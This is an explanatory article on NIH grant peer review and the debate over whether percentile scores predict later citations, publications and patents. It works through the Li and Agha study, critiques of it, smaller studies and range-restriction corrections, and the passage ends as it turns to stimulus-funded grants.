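# How well grant peer review scores predict later research impact

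## How does a written proposal become a score, and what would it mean for the score to predict impact?

Most public funders of science use peer review to choose which projects to fund. Researchers write proposals, other experts read and score them, and the funder pays for those that score best, more or less in order, until the money runs out. Funders receive more good proposals than they can afford, and they must rank them before the research is done. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the world's largest funder of biomedical research. In fiscal year 2025 it received 42,022 applications for its standard project grant, the R01, and close equivalents, according to NIH's *Fiscal Year 2025 By the Numbers* (2026). It made 5,471 awards, a success rate of 13.0%, down from 21.6% two years earlier.

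At those odds, it matters a good deal how well the scores forecast what the research will achieve, which is called their predictive validity. Large studies of NIH grants have produced conflicting findings on this, and the conflict is hard to understand without knowing how a panel arrives at a score and what researchers then compare it with.

### From proposal to payline

When a biologist submits an R01 proposal to study how a bacterium resists a drug, NIH sends it to a review group, usually one of about 200 standing committees called study sections. The members are mostly scientists from outside the government. According to NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026), at least three members, the assigned reviewers, write critiques and enter preliminary scores from 1 (best) to 9.

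Since January 2025, NIH reviewers have given one score for the importance of the research and another for its rigor and feasibility. They no longer score the applicant's expertise and resources, and say only whether these are sufficient for the work. NIH made this change to limit the influence of scientific reputation, according to its *Simplified Peer Review Framework*. Each reviewer also gives an overall impact score for the likelihood that the project will exert "a sustained, powerful influence" on its field. Because this score is defined as a forecast, it is reasonable to check it against what later happened.

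Reviewers set the overall score by weighing the criteria as they see fit, not by averaging the separate scores, according to *Scoring & Summary Statements*, a guide from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), one of the NIH institutes that fund grants. They can give an exceptional score to work that is not innovative if the field needs it. The guide also warns applicants that clear presentation can "make or break" an application, so the score may partly measure writing.

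The panel then triages the applications. In ordinary years it discusses only the half with the best preliminary scores, and the rest get written critiques but no final score. According to NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026), NIH cut the share that most panels discuss to between 30% and 35% after a lapse in government funding in 2025 and a record number of applications, though applications in the middle third can still win funding. Anyone who later wants to test the final scores will therefore have none for a large share of applications.

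Suppose the biologist's proposal reaches panel discussion. After the discussion, the assigned reviewers say whether they have changed their minds, and every voting member privately gives the proposal a whole-number score. On a panel of eighteen, eight members might give a 2, nine a 3, and one a 5, for an average of 2.67. NIH rounds this to 2.7 and multiplies by ten, so the final score is 27. The votes are not independent, because the other members can see the assigned reviewers' scores before marking their own. Many of the grants in the published studies were scored on an older scale, which CTSpedia's *What happens to your grant application after it is submitted to NIH?* describes as running from 100 (best) to 500 (worst).

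A score of 27 means little on its own because some panels are more generous than others and reviewers tend to give better scores over time, a drift that NIAID's *Questions and Answers Table of Contents* calls "priority score creep". To correct for both, NIH converts the scores of most R01 applications into percentiles, where 0 is best and 100 is worst. Each proposal is ranked against the applications the same panel reviewed at its last three meetings, according to *Scoring and Summary Statements* from NINDS, NIH's neurology institute. A proposal at the 5th percentile ranks above 95% of that group. The biologist's 27 might fall at the 14th percentile in a strict panel and at the 22nd in a lenient one.

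An institute then decides whether to fund the proposal. About half of the institutes used to set a payline, the worst percentile score they would normally fund (NIH, 2025). NIH told them to stop relying on paylines from January 2026 and has since proposed to stop releasing the scores as well. When NIAID's R01 payline was 12, the institute automatically funded every application at the 12th percentile or better that had no administrative problem. The biologist, at 14, would have missed by two points. Between 2012 and 2018, NIAID's R01 payline varied between 8 and 13, while researchers new to NIH funding had an easier payline of 12 to 18, according to NIAID's archive.

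A payline differs from a success rate, which is the share of reviewed applications that win funding, and the two can be far apart, according to NIH's *Success Rates, Percentiles, Paylines*. The payline also did not decide every case. According to the National Institute of Mental Health's *Peer Review Process*, an advisory council reviews the panel's recommendations and the institute's director makes the final decision. Directors have sometimes rejected a proposal inside the payline or funded one beyond it, though they did so sparingly in the years that researchers have studied most. Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?*, an annotated edition of a study from the journal *Science*, covers 137,215 R01 grants that NIH funded from 1980 to 2008. Their average percentile score was 14.2, and only about 1% had a score worse than 50.

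NIH's review procedure is one of several, so findings about its scores may not apply to other funders. The European Research Council (ERC) judges proposals in two steps. At the first, panel members see a five-page case for the idea and the applicant's record, and normally three of them mark the project from 1 to 5, where 5 is the best (at NIH, 1 is the best). The panel must discuss any proposal with at least one mark above 3.5. It considers feasibility in detail only at the second step, when outside referees join in and everyone reads the full plan. The council's president, Leptin (2025), argued in *Changes to the ERC evaluation procedures* that discussing those details too early can lead panels to reject projects that are risky but well planned. Applicants to the UK's Medical Research Council (MRC) can usually answer their reviewers before the panel meets, according to MRC's *What happens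 after you submit your proposal*. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) relies more on its own staff. A memo from NSF (2025) lowered the minimum to two reviews per proposal and announced that programme officers could recommend an award without any panel discussion.

### What counts as impact, and what counts as predicting it

Researchers test a score by comparing it with an outcome, and the *Science* study used several. It counted the publications that acknowledged a grant within five years of approval, and the citations to those publications, meaning the later papers that list them as references. It counted patents that acknowledged NIH support and patents that cited a publication from the grant. It also counted hit publications, which are papers among the most cited of their year, using separate cutoffs of the top 0.1%, 1% and 5%.

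Hits should be counted separately because citations are so uneven. The median grant in the study drew 116 citations, but the mean was 291 because a minority of grants drew far more than the rest. A funder that hopes for breakthroughs cares mainly about that minority, and a panel could be good at sorting ordinary projects while missing it. All of these counts are proxies for impact. Neely (2026) reported in *NIH Issues RFI on Measuring and Rewarding Scientific Impact* that NIH asked in June 2026 for indicators that go beyond publication and citation counts.

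There are also several ways to express how well a score predicts an outcome, and they can leave very different impressions of the same data. Imagine five funded grants with percentile scores of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, whose papers go on to collect 100, 40, 80, 20 and 60 citations respectively. (Five grants are far too few to conclude anything from, but the arithmetic is the same for a hundred thousand.)

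The correlation between two quantities runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that they have no straight-line relation. For these five grants, the correlation between percentile and citations is −0.5. Lower percentile scores are better, so a panel that predicts citations well produces a negative correlation.

Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in citations that the scores explain, here 0.25. The other three quarters comes from other causes, including luck. Even so, the straight line that best fits the same five grants falls by five citations for every percentile point, from 80 at the 2nd percentile to 40 at the 10th. One author could therefore truthfully write that the best-scored grant has twice the expected citations of the worst-scored, and another that the scores leave most of the variation in citations unexplained.

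AUC, short for "area under the curve", suits outcomes that either happen or do not. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success was scored better than a randomly chosen non-success, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. If a success is a grant with at least 70 citations, two of the five grants qualify, at percentiles 2 and 6, and three do not, at 4, 8 and 10. That makes six pairs of a success and a non-success. The success has the better score in every pair except the one at 6 and 4, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, not on how far apart they are.

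Value added, the most demanding of these measures, is what a score predicts beyond what the applicant's past record already predicts. The *Science* study points out that if researchers at elite institutions generally produce more highly cited work, a system that rewarded institutional rank without reading the applications could appear to predict impact well. Suppose applicants with strong records go on to average 100 citations and those with modest records average 40, and a panel gives everyone in the first group the same good score and everyone in the second the same poor score. The scores would predict citations well but add no value, because the funder could have made the same predictions from the applicants' CVs.

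In a second version of the example, scores also vary within each group. Among applicants with strong records, the better-scored half average 110 citations and the other half 90. Among those with modest records, the better-scored half average 50 and the other half 30. Between applicants with similar records, a better score goes with 20 more citations on average, and that difference is the panel's value added. In real data, researchers make this comparison by controlling statistically for earlier publications, grants, degrees and institutions. The value added can be zero or negative if reviewers are biased or mistaken, or if they care about something other than citations.

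### Prediction, the effect of money, and the alternatives

Whether scores predict results is a separate question from whether funding improves results. If the payline is the 12th percentile, two equally good laboratories could score at the 12th and 13th percentiles, and only the first would get a grant. The first might then keep its staff and publish six papers, while the second lets people go and publishes two. That gap is evidence that money helps, but it doesn't show whether the panel can tell good proposals from bad ones, because a panel that chose at random would produce the same gap. The *Science* study therefore compared funded grants only with one another, so that getting funded could not explain why the better-scored ones did better or worse. This design leaves out nearly all the proposals that reviewers liked least.

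A correlation between scores and results cannot show on its own whether review beats another way of choosing proposals. Suppose a funder can pay for 100 of 500 proposals. The panel's choices would average 70 citations each and a random draw 60, so the scores do predict citations to some extent. But if the 100 applicants with the most-cited earlier work would have averaged 72, the funder could have done slightly better without asking anyone to read a proposal. Scores that predict only weakly may still be worth having if the alternatives predict worse and the gain justifies the hours that applicants and reviewers put in.

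People who fund alignment research, which is work on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend, also have to choose among projects that nobody has yet carried out. They can ask each applicant for a written justification, which explains why the project is worth doing and how it will work. One kind, a theory of impact, sets out the steps from a project's results to the good it is meant to do. For example, a project might produce a new test for deception in language models, which a developer then uses before release to keep a deceptive model from reaching the public. A written justification may leave out much of what makes a project succeed, such as research taste, which is a researcher's skill at picking promising problems. Researchers cannot put all of that skill into words, so reviewers cannot fully judge it from a proposal. Evidence from biomedicine is useful to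 these funders mainly because there is so much of it. NIH has scored proposals for decades and can compare those scores with the results of well over a hundred thousand completed grants, many times more than any funder of alignment research has made.

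## Among funded grants, do better scores go with more citations?

The largest test of NIH scores is a *Science* study of 137,215 R01 grants, which the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha published in April 2015. They found that better scores go with more citations, publications and patents, even among applicants with similar records. In February 2016, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall published a re-analysis of three quarters of the same grants. Although they hardly disagreed with Li and Agha about the numbers, they concluded that percentile scores predict a grant's productivity poorly.

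### What survives the controls

Of the grants in Li and Agha's sample, 56% paid for new projects and the rest renewed earlier ones. Li and Agha modeled citations with a Poisson regression, a standard model for counts, in which each extra percentile point multiplies the expected number of citations by a fixed factor. With score as the only predictor, that factor was about 0.98, so a grant scored one point worse received about 2% fewer citations on average. They mostly report the change over one standard deviation, a measure of how widely values spread around their average. The standard deviation of these funded grants' scores was 10.17 points, and a score worse by that much went with 18.6% fewer citations, which is the 2% drop compounded over 10.17 points.

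This pattern could appear even if reviewers judged the proposals poorly. Li and Agha therefore added controls in stages to test other explanations one at a time. Each model in the table includes the controls from the models above it, and the percentages show how much lower the outcomes are when a score is 10.17 points worse.

| Model | Control added | Rival explanation | Fewer citations | Fewer publications |
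|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | | 18.6% | 14.6% |
| 2 | Review panel and year; NIH institute | Older grants have had longer to gather citations, and some fields cite more than others | 19.6% | 8.8% |
| 3 | Applicant's publications, citations and hit publications in the past five years | Reviewers reward a strong CV | 15.2% | 7.4% |
| 4 | Degrees, and years since the last one | Established scientists attract both good scores and citations because they are established | 15.4% | 7.5% |
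| 5 | Earlier NIH grants | Reviewers reward skill at writing proposals | 15.2% | 7.4% |
| 6 | Institution's rank; gender; ethnicity | Prestige, connections and resources | 14.8% | 7.3% |

Model 2 in effect compares grants that the same panel reviewed in the same year, and it also separates renewals from new projects. The figure for citations does not drop, but the figure for publications drops by well over a third, so much of the raw link between scores and publication counts came from differences between fields, years and kinds of grant.

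In Model 3, Li and Agha test whether review scores predict citations beyond what the applicant's record already predicts. When they control for the applicant's recent publications and how often other scientists had cited them, the citation figure falls from 19.6% to 15.2%. These measures therefore account for about a quarter of the scores' apparent predictive power, but not the rest.

The estimate changes little across the last three models, and Li and Agha take this as a sign that prestige and connections are not the main reason scores predict citations. The strength of that argument depends on how well the controls measure what they are meant to. Whether someone has held an NIH grant is a crude measure of how well they write proposals, especially as 70% of the applicants had already held an R01. In their supplement, Li and Agha also controlled for past publications in much finer detail,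 going back ten years and splitting each measure into 25 bands. The effect of one percentile point on citations then fell from 1.6% to 1.3%. Still better information about applicants' track records might reduce the effect further, though what remains is far from zero.

Some of their other checks test the role of reputation more directly. If reviewers were mostly rewarding fame, scores should predict less well for people who have had little time to become famous. For researchers within ten years of their final degree, a score one point better went with about 1.5% more citations, against 1.4% for everyone else. The effect was also almost the same for applicants with no earlier NIH funding as for those who had some. The amount of money each grant received made no difference either, so the better results of the best-scored projects can't be explained simply by bigger NIH budgets.

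The effect was weaker, at 1.0% per point, when Li and Agha counted all the papers an applicant published in the next five years, including those that didn't acknowledge the grant. They had expected this because panels score a single proposal, not the applicant's other work.

### The best scores carry most of the information

With all the controls in place, the link with scores was stronger for more highly cited papers. A score one standard deviation worse went with 16.0% fewer publications in the top 5% by citations, 19.1% fewer in the top 1% and 22.1% fewer in the top 0.1%. It also went with about 14% fewer patents, whether counting those that acknowledged the grant or those that cited its publications. Patents can take many years to appear, so Li and Agha think their method understates the link between scores and patents.

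These percentages apply to small numbers. Papers in the top 0.1% are so rare that the sample produced about one for every twenty grants.

Li and Agha then tested whether a ten-point difference in score predicts the same difference in impact everywhere on the scale. They estimated how many citations each grant would receive given its field, year and applicant, subtracted that from the actual number, and plotted the remainder against the score. The curve fell most steeply among the best scores. A grant near the 0th percentile could expect 0.05 more papers in the top 0.1% than a similar grant near the 10th, which is as many such papers as the average grant produces. Between the 20th and 30th percentiles, the difference was only 0.0004. Among grants scored 15 or better, a one-point difference in score went with a 2.9% difference in citations, compared with 1.6% in the full sample.

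Scores were much less useful for predicting which grants would lead to rarely cited papers. Better-scored grants produced slightly *more* papers in the bottom half by citations, and the number in the bottom fifth had no visible relation to the score. Choosing grants by score would give a funder more highly cited papers, but no fewer that hardly anyone cites.

The relation reverses among the 1% or so of grants with scores worse than 50, where worse scores went with more citations. NIH staff had chosen these projects against the panel's ranking, and Li and Agha suggest that the staff saw promise that the panel missed. That may well be right, but it isn't evidence about the many other proposals with equally poor scores that the staff left unfunded.

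### The same grants, cut off at the 20th percentile

Fang and colleagues objected that the *Science* study included many grants with scores worse than 40, which would have little chance of funding today. NIH paylines have seldom gone beyond the 20th percentile and in recent years have often been close to the 10th. An institute with a payline of 10 has to decide whether a proposal at 8 is more promising than one at 13, and knowing that both scored better than a proposal at 45 doesn't help. Fang and colleagues therefore kept only the 102,740 grants scored 20 or better.

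Within that range, each additional percentile point went with 9.6 fewer citations and 0.13 fewer publications. The relation was real, but it explained less than 1% of the variation among individual grants (the squared correlation, or r-squared, was 0.0078). A random forest, a machine-learning method that can fit curves and jumps that a straight line misses, explained only about 1%.

Fang and colleagues also split the grants into two halves at 128 citations. The more-cited half had an average percentile score of 9.2 and the less-cited half 9.9. The AUC was 0.54, little better than guessing. They added that if NIH could fund only half of these grants and chose by score, a grant in the more-cited half would have a 58% chance of being funded. That figure looks too high. An AUC of 0.54 fits a chance nearer 53%, compared with 50% under random selection.

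They found that 334 of the 1,987 grants with a percentile score of zero, or 17%, produced no citations. This is hard to interpret because they give no matching figure for grants at the 10th or 20th percentile, so 17% could be unusually low. Some of the 334 grants may also have led to papers whose authors forgot to acknowledge them.

Fang and colleagues also compared the average citations at each whole-number score. Grants scored 2 or better drew significantly more citations than grants with worse scores, but they found no such difference from 3 onwards. They concluded that panels can't tell good projects apart between the 3rd and 20th percentiles, where paylines fall, and suggested that NIH might as well choose among the top 20% by lottery.

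### How both sets of numbers can be right

If grants scored at the 5th percentile averaged 340 citations, grants scored at the 15th percentile would average 96 fewer, or 244, based on Fang and colleagues' slope. That gap is sizeable, at about a third of the citations the average grant in the *Science* study received. But the standard deviation of citations across grants in that study was 574, six times the gap, and both groups include grants with no citations and grants with thousands.

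The difference in citations between two grants drawn at random, one from each group, has a standard deviation of about 812 (574 times the square root of 2), which is much larger than the average advantage of 96. If citations followed a bell curve, the better-scored grant would have more citations about 55% of the time. A few grants collect so many citations that the real distribution isn't a bell curve, but 55% is close to the AUC of 0.54.

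With 100 grants from each group, chance differences begin to average out. The standard deviation of the difference between the two groups' average citations falls to about 81, and the better-scored group has the higher average roughly seven times in eight. With 1,000 grants from each group, the standard deviation falls to 26, and the better-scored group is almost certain to have more citations, with an expected lead of about 96,000 in total.

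The tiny r-squared follows from the same figures. A correlation equals the slope times the standard deviation of the scores, divided by the standard deviation of the outcome. Among grants scored 20 or better, the scores have a standard deviation of about 5.6 points, so the correlation is −9.6 × 5.6 ÷ 574, or about −0.09. Squared, that is about 0.009, close to the 0.0078 that Fang and colleagues reported. "Less than 1% of the variation" and "a third of the average grant's citations" therefore describe the same result.

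The sceptics found a steeper slope than Li and Agha did. In their analysis, each one-point improvement in score went with 9.6 more citations, compared with 5.3 when Li and Agha fitted a straight line to the full sample without controls. The full sample has a lower average slope because it includes grants beyond the 20th percentile, where the relation is flatter, and beyond the 50th, where it reverses. Removing those grants strengthened the relation between scores and average citations, but the sceptics also showed that this relation helps little in predicting the citations of any one grant.

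NIH funds thousands of grants a year, so a modest difference in average citations adds up. For a single applicant, the difference is small compared with the variation between grants. If the payline is the 12th percentile and an applicant scores at the 14th, the two-point gap corresponds to about 19 citations, while the standard deviation is 574. That gap is too small to justify the rejection on the ground that a project at the 12th percentile would have more impact.

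Fang and colleagues' tests do not establish that scores between 3 and 20 carry no information. Each of the 21 whole-number scores from 0 to 20 has about 4,900 grants. With a standard deviation of 574 citations, the difference between the averages at two neighbouring scores has a standard error (the typical size of chance error) of about 12 citations. The slope predicts a difference of 9.6 citations, but a conventional test would call the difference significant only if it exceeded about 23. Such a test would therefore miss the difference more than eight times in ten, even if the slope were exactly what Fang and colleagues measured. The slope, which is estimated from all the grants at once, is 28 times its standard error.

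One would therefore expect no significant differences between neighbouring scores whether citations declined gently and steadily or not at all. Li and Agha's curve supports a decline, because it kept falling to the 50th percentile, though less steeply after the first few points.

Because Fang and colleagues split the grants at the median, the AUC also treats a grant with 130 citations and one with 5,000 as equal successes. If panels are best at spotting exceptional projects, as the results for hit publications suggest, the AUC will understate their ability.

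Fang and colleagues noted two trends that might make even the weak relation overstate how well reviewers predict citations. Citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004 while paylines tightened, so newer grants would tend to have both better scores and more citations even if reviewers had no ability to predict impact. Fang and colleagues could not adjust for this, but Li and Agha could, and they found that the relation held among grants from the same panel and year. It also held, at 2.9% per point, when they applied all their controls to grants scored 15 or better, close to the range in dispute.

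The other reason is that NIH often funds proposals beyond the payline late in the fiscal year and with reduced budgets, which could hold back their results. Li and Agha put the current rate of out-of-order funding at under 3%, but a Government Accountability Office report cited by Fang and colleagues found that 13% of R01s funded from 2003 to 2007 had scores worse than the payline. However, controlling for award size did not weaken the relation between scores and citations, as it should have if reduced budgets were producing it.

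### What smaller studies found

Jeremy Berg had looked at the question several years earlier, when he directed the National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS), which funds basic biomedical research. In two posts on the institute's blog, the second titled *Productivity Metrics and Peer Review Scores, Continued* (2011), he followed 789 R01 grants it had funded in 2006. By April 2011, papers from those grants had been cited 79,295 times.

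Berg ranked the grants from best score to worst and kept a running total of their citations. If scores were unrelated to citations, the better-scored half would hold about half of the citations. He measured the departure from that pattern with a Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that would be 0 if citations were spread evenly across the ranking. He got 0.096, 3.5 standard deviations above what random ordering produced in simulations. If average citations fell in a straight line from the best score to the worst, a coefficient of 0.096 would mean that the better-scored half received about 57% of the citations. Fang and colleagues' slope implies nearly the same split.

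The relation was clearer for renewals than for new projects. Among new grants, average citations dipped slightly towards the 12th percentile and then rose again. Li and Agha later found a smaller difference, with 1.8% more citations per point for renewals and 1.3% for new grants. It makes sense that reviewers forecast better when a project already has results. However, Berg's data offer little support for the *Science* study's finding on highly cited papers, since such papers were spread fairly evenly across the range of scores. He had one year's grants and only about four years of publications, which is little data for judging rare events.

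In *Scientific approaches to science policy*, Berg (2013) called the level of prediction modest but described it as some of the first direct evidence that peer review can identify more productive applications. He also stressed that productivity did not drop noticeably even near the 20th percentile, and inferred that paylines well below that level leave good science unfunded. Fang and colleagues cite another 2013 article by Berg as finding no correlation between scores and publications among more than 400 renewals. This seems inconsistent with the blog posts, where renewals showed the clearer trend.

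The best-known null result comes from a study of 1,492 cardiovascular R01 grants funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Danthi and colleagues (2014) found no consistent tendency for grants with better percentile scores to receive more citations, even after accounting for factors such as grant length, the number of authors on each paper and whether the applicant was an early-stage investigator. In an exploratory machine-learning analysis, however, they found signs that the very best-scored grants produced more of the most highly cited papers.

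A small sample is unlikely to explain this null result. If the correlation at NHLBI had been as strong as the 0.09 in the NIH-wide data, a study of 1,492 grants would have had about a 90% chance of detecting it. The correlation may be weaker for cardiovascular research, or the measures may have obscured it. Some of the same researchers returned to these grants in *Prior publication productivity, grant percentile ranking, and topic-normalized citation impact* (Kaltman, Evans and colleagues, 2014). They acknowledged that the original analysis had not accounted for how productive the applicants already were, and that it had compared raw citation counts across fields, years and types of article.

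In a larger NHLBI study of 6,873 grants over thirty years, scores were also hardly better than guessing at identifying which grants led to a paper in the top 10% by citations. The AUC was 0.52, where 0.5 is chance, according to Wang's (2026) summary in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*. The top 10% is a much lower bar than the top 0.1%, where Li and Agha found the biggest effect.

Outside government, Gallo, Carpenter and colleagues (2014) reported an apparently far stronger relation in *The Validation of Peer Review through Research Impact Measures*. They worked with the American Institute of Biological Sciences (AIBS), which runs peer review for other organisations, and studied a biomedical programme whose funder they could not name for contractual reasons. The programme received 2,063 applications between 1999 and 2006 and funded 227. Scores ran from 1.0 (best) to 5.0, and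 the study compared them with each project's total citations, adjusted for the age of its papers. The main result was an R-squared of 0.44, more than fifty times the figure Fang and colleagues obtained.

Most of that contrast comes from averaging. Gallo and colleagues averaged the citations of projects with identical scores, then fitted a line through the 21 averages. Averaging removes most of the luck that makes single projects unpredictable. Treating the NIH data the same way would give an R-squared above 0.9, assuming about 4,900 grants at each whole-number score and a straight-line fall of 9.6 citations per point. The 0.44 therefore measures how well scores track the average citations of a group, not how accurately they forecast the citations of one proposal.

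In a simpler and more informative comparison from the same paper, projects with scores of 1.7 or better drew significantly more citations than the rest (p = 0.008, so chance alone would produce a difference this large less than once in a hundred tries). Gallo and colleagues had left out one project with an exceptionally high citation total so that it would not create a false trend. Its score of 1.3 was better than the median for funded projects, so keeping it would have made the reviewers look better at predicting citations. Highly cited projects like this one also matter most to the total, since 30% of the funded projects accounted for 89% of the programme's citation impact.

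Gallo and colleagues suggest two reasons why their panels may have had an advantage over NIH's, though they tested neither. AIBS recruited mostly new reviewers each year to suit the applications. It also treated every application as new, whereas NIH applicants could revise a rejected proposal in response to the reviewers' comments, which might improve the score without improving the science.

### How researchers read the evidence now

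Later papers have tended to oversimplify these findings. For example, *Association of percentile ranking with citation impact and productivity* (2015), a study of National Institute of Mental Health grants, described earlier NIH and NSF reports as suggesting no association between scores and citations, even though Berg had found a weak but significant one.

The January 2025 article *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* combined the *Science* study with the re-analysis and stated that there is "essentially no signal" between the top 2% and the top 20%, citing the AUC of 0.54. But Fang and colleagues calculated that AUC for all grants scored from 0 to 20, including the top 2%, so it cannot show where in the range the signal stops. The article also suggests that reviewers may agree on the top 2% because those applicants are already famous. Li and Agha's results for early-career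 researchers count against fame as the main explanation, although they did not check the top scores separately.

The usual summary in 2026 is that peer review predicts research impact only weakly. *Why do reviewers disagree?*, a paper from September, quotes a review of the literature that called it "at best, a weak predictor of future research performance". Wang describes the evidence on panel scores as mixed and cites a systematic review of 105 studies that agrees. The NIH data support the description "weak" for single proposals, but it fits a funder's whole portfolio less well, because average citations there differ reliably by score.

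Wang also added new data from the International Conference on Learning Representations, a large machine-learning conference that publishes reviewers' scores for rejected papers as well as accepted ones. Using 10,625 submissions rejected from 2017 to 2024, Wang compared filling extra conference places with the highest-scoring papers and filling them at random. Choosing by average score selected papers with more citations over two years, for all four numbers of extra places tested. However, Wang could verify later citations for only 69.8% of the rejections, and the reviewers were judging finished papers with results, which is easier than judging a plan. Even so, the average score helped predict citations among rejected submissions, which studies of funded grants cannot test.

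## What can be learned when rejected proposals are seldom carried out?

Researchers seldom carry out a rejected proposal in the form that reviewers read, usually because they lack the money. Nobody can count the citations of a project that never happened, so most studies of grant scores compare very good scores with slightly less good ones. These studies therefore provide little evidence about whether panels reject the right proposals.

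Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, argued that because of this gap, no correlation between the scores of funded grants and their citations could properly test NIH peer review. In their view, nobody had yet run a proper test. Both worked at the Center for Scientific Review, which runs most of NIH's review panels, so they had a stake in the answer, but they also had records of the applications that NIH turned down.

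### What happens between the score and the grant

Those records covered 39,337 applications for new R01 grants in 2007 and 2008. Panels discussed 48% of them and NIH funded 17.4%, or 6,830. NIH funded about 95% of the applications that scored at the 10th percentile or better. The share fell to 86% between the 10th and 15th percentiles, 57% between the 15th and 20th, one in six between the 25th and 30th, and about one in thirty between the 35th and 40th. As a result, 97% of the funded applications had scores of 30 or better. The range was even narrower at the institute that Berg directed, where 93% of the R01s funded in 2006 scored below 20, according to NIGMS's *Scoring Analysis*.

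A narrow range of scores weakens a correlation even when the scores are good predictors, an effect called range restriction. Lindner and Nakamura illustrate it with a screening test that the psychologist Robert Thorndike developed for trainee pilots. Test scores had a correlation of 0.64 with finishing flight school, but only 0.18 among the best-scoring 13%. Nearly everyone in that group had plenty of aptitude, so other factors, such as health or luck, did more to determine who finished.

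The few funded grants with poor scores are also unusual, because institute staff read the applications and critiques and look for proposals that stand out from others with similar scores. About 15% of awards went to applications that would not have been funded if each institute had gone strictly by score. The proportion ranged from 3% at the National Institute on Aging to 42% at a small centre for complementary medicine.

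Suppose that six proposals at the 28th percentile would, if funded, draw 20, 60, 80, 110, 130 and 500 citations, an average of 150, and that grants at the 8th percentile average 300. If the staff fund only the proposal that will draw 500, a researcher who studies funded grants will find 500 citations at the 28th percentile and 300 at the 8th. Worse scores will seem to predict more citations, although the panel ranked the two groups correctly. Real staff can't predict citations that well. They may also choose a proposal for other reasons, such as its relevance to a neglected disease whose papers attract few citations, and then the scores would seem to predict citations better than they do.

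The third complaint is that institutes change projects after the review. Applicants received smaller budgets than they had requested, for shorter periods, and those with worse scores had larger cuts and waited longer for their awards. Lindner and Nakamura infer that institutes use this time to negotiate improvements, for example by having applicants correct a weak design or drop a flawed experiment. The panel would then have scored a different version of the project from the one carried out. However, Lindner and Nakamura measured only money and time, not changes to the research plans. A smaller budget might equally mean a weaker project, so it is unclear whether these changes make scores look more or less predictive.

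### Does the money follow the score?

Li and Agha had anticipated the complaint about hand-picking. They argued that NIH institutes almost always fund applications in order of score until the money runs out. If so, whether an application is funded depends almost entirely on its score, year and institute, all of which their models take into account. Staff would then have little room to choose for reasons the data don't record.

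Lindner and Nakamura's figures support this for the best scores. An institute that funds 95% of the applications in a range has hardly selected among them. The argument is weaker for worse scores. Institutes had different paylines, so 57% of applications between the 15th and 20th percentiles could have been funded without any hand-picking, with each institute strictly following its own payline. But 15% of awards were made out of order in the last two years of Li and Agha's sample, compared with the rate of under 3% that Li and Agha gave.

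Part of this disagreement probably comes from differing definitions. Lindner and Nakamura counted an award as out of order if its percentile score was worse than the institute's overall award rate. At an institute that funded 18% of its applications, every award beyond the 18th percentile would count, even one that followed a published rule, such as the easier payline for newer researchers. Some of the other awards they counted were genuine exceptions that institute directors made.

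Li and Agha's best defence is a check in their supplement. If hand-picking created the link between scores and citations, the link should be weaker among grants scored 15 or better, because institutes funded nearly all proposals with such scores. The link was instead nearly twice as strong in this group as in the full sample, so hand-picking cannot explain why scores predict citations near the top of the range. It could help explain why scores seem to predict so little further down, where institutes funded at most one proposal in six and may have chosen the most promising.

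NIH has told its institutes to stop relying on paylines, so staff have more room to choose among proposals at every score. Funded grants may therefore cover a wider range of scores, but funding decisions will depend less on the score. That will make it harder for future researchers to separate how well scores predict impact from the effect of staff choices.

### Estimating the correlation across all applicants

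Statisticians have a standard correction for range restriction:

r_full = r × u / √(1 + r² × (u² − 1))

Here r is the correlation among funded grants and r_full is the correlation across all applicants. The ratio u is the standard deviation of all applicants' scores divided by that of funded applicants' scores.

The formula rests on the assumption that removing the worse scores narrows the spread of scores but changes neither the slope of the line nor the scatter of results around it. In Fang and colleagues' data, the scores have a standard deviation of 5.6 points. With the slope from the same data, differences in score account for a spread of about 54 citations, compared with a scatter of almost 600 from everything else. If percentiles run evenly from 0 to 100, their standard deviation is 28.9, so differences in score would account for a spread of about 277 citations on the same line, with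 the scatter unchanged.

Fang and colleagues' r-squared of 0.0078 corresponds to a correlation of 0.088 (ignoring the minus sign), and u is 28.9 divided by 5.6, or about 5. The top of the formula is then 0.088 × 5, or 0.44, and the bottom is the square root of 1 + 0.0078 × 24, or 1.09. Dividing the two gives a corrected correlation of about 0.4. With this correction, the scores explain about 16% of the variation in citations, up from less than 1%.

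This is a large change to make without new data, and the result is probably too high. The average grant in the *Science* study had a score of 14.2 and drew 291 citations. If citations kept falling from there by 9.6 per point, they would reach zero near the 45th percentile, and more than half of all applicants would have a negative number. The real decline must therefore slow as scores get worse. Li and Agha's curve does flatten among worse scores, though hand-picking may account for part of the flattening.

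The corrected figure depends heavily on what one assumes about the proposals that nobody carried out:

| Assumption | Correlation between scores and citations |
|---|---|
| No correction: funded grants scored 20 or better | 0.09 |
| The straight line continues to the 100th percentile | 0.4 |
| The straight line continues, but only to the 50th percentile | 0.2 |
| Citations fall by 2% per point to the 100th percentile | 0.15 to 0.25 |

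The third row roughly covers the proposals that panels discuss in an ordinary year. It may be the fairest test of the final scores, since the other half of proposals never receive one. The last row uses Li and Agha's estimate without controls, under which citations can approach zero but not fall below it. The result is nearer 0.15 if the scatter stays at 574 citations for every score, and nearer 0.25 if it shrinks along with the average.

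A correlation of about 0.2 is more plausible than 0.4, although neither has been measured. If scores and citations both followed bell curves, a correlation of 0.2 would mean that the better-scored of two randomly chosen proposals drew more citations about 56% of the time. The generous correction, which gives 0.4, would raise that to 63%, so a panel would still be wrong about more than a third of such pairs.

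The correction also assumes that the score alone decides which proposals drop out of the data, an assumption that Lindner and Nakamura dispute. No formula can correct for staff choosing on grounds that researchers cannot see. Addressing that problem requires funding proposals that would normally have been rejected and observing how they do.

### When extra money reached proposals beyond the payline

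In February 2009 the US Congress passed an economic stimulus law that gave NIH $10.4 billion to spend within two years. NIH used part of it to fund proposals that had good reviews but had narrowly missed funding. The applicants wrote those proposals before anyone knew about the money, so they could not have tailored them to the stimulus.

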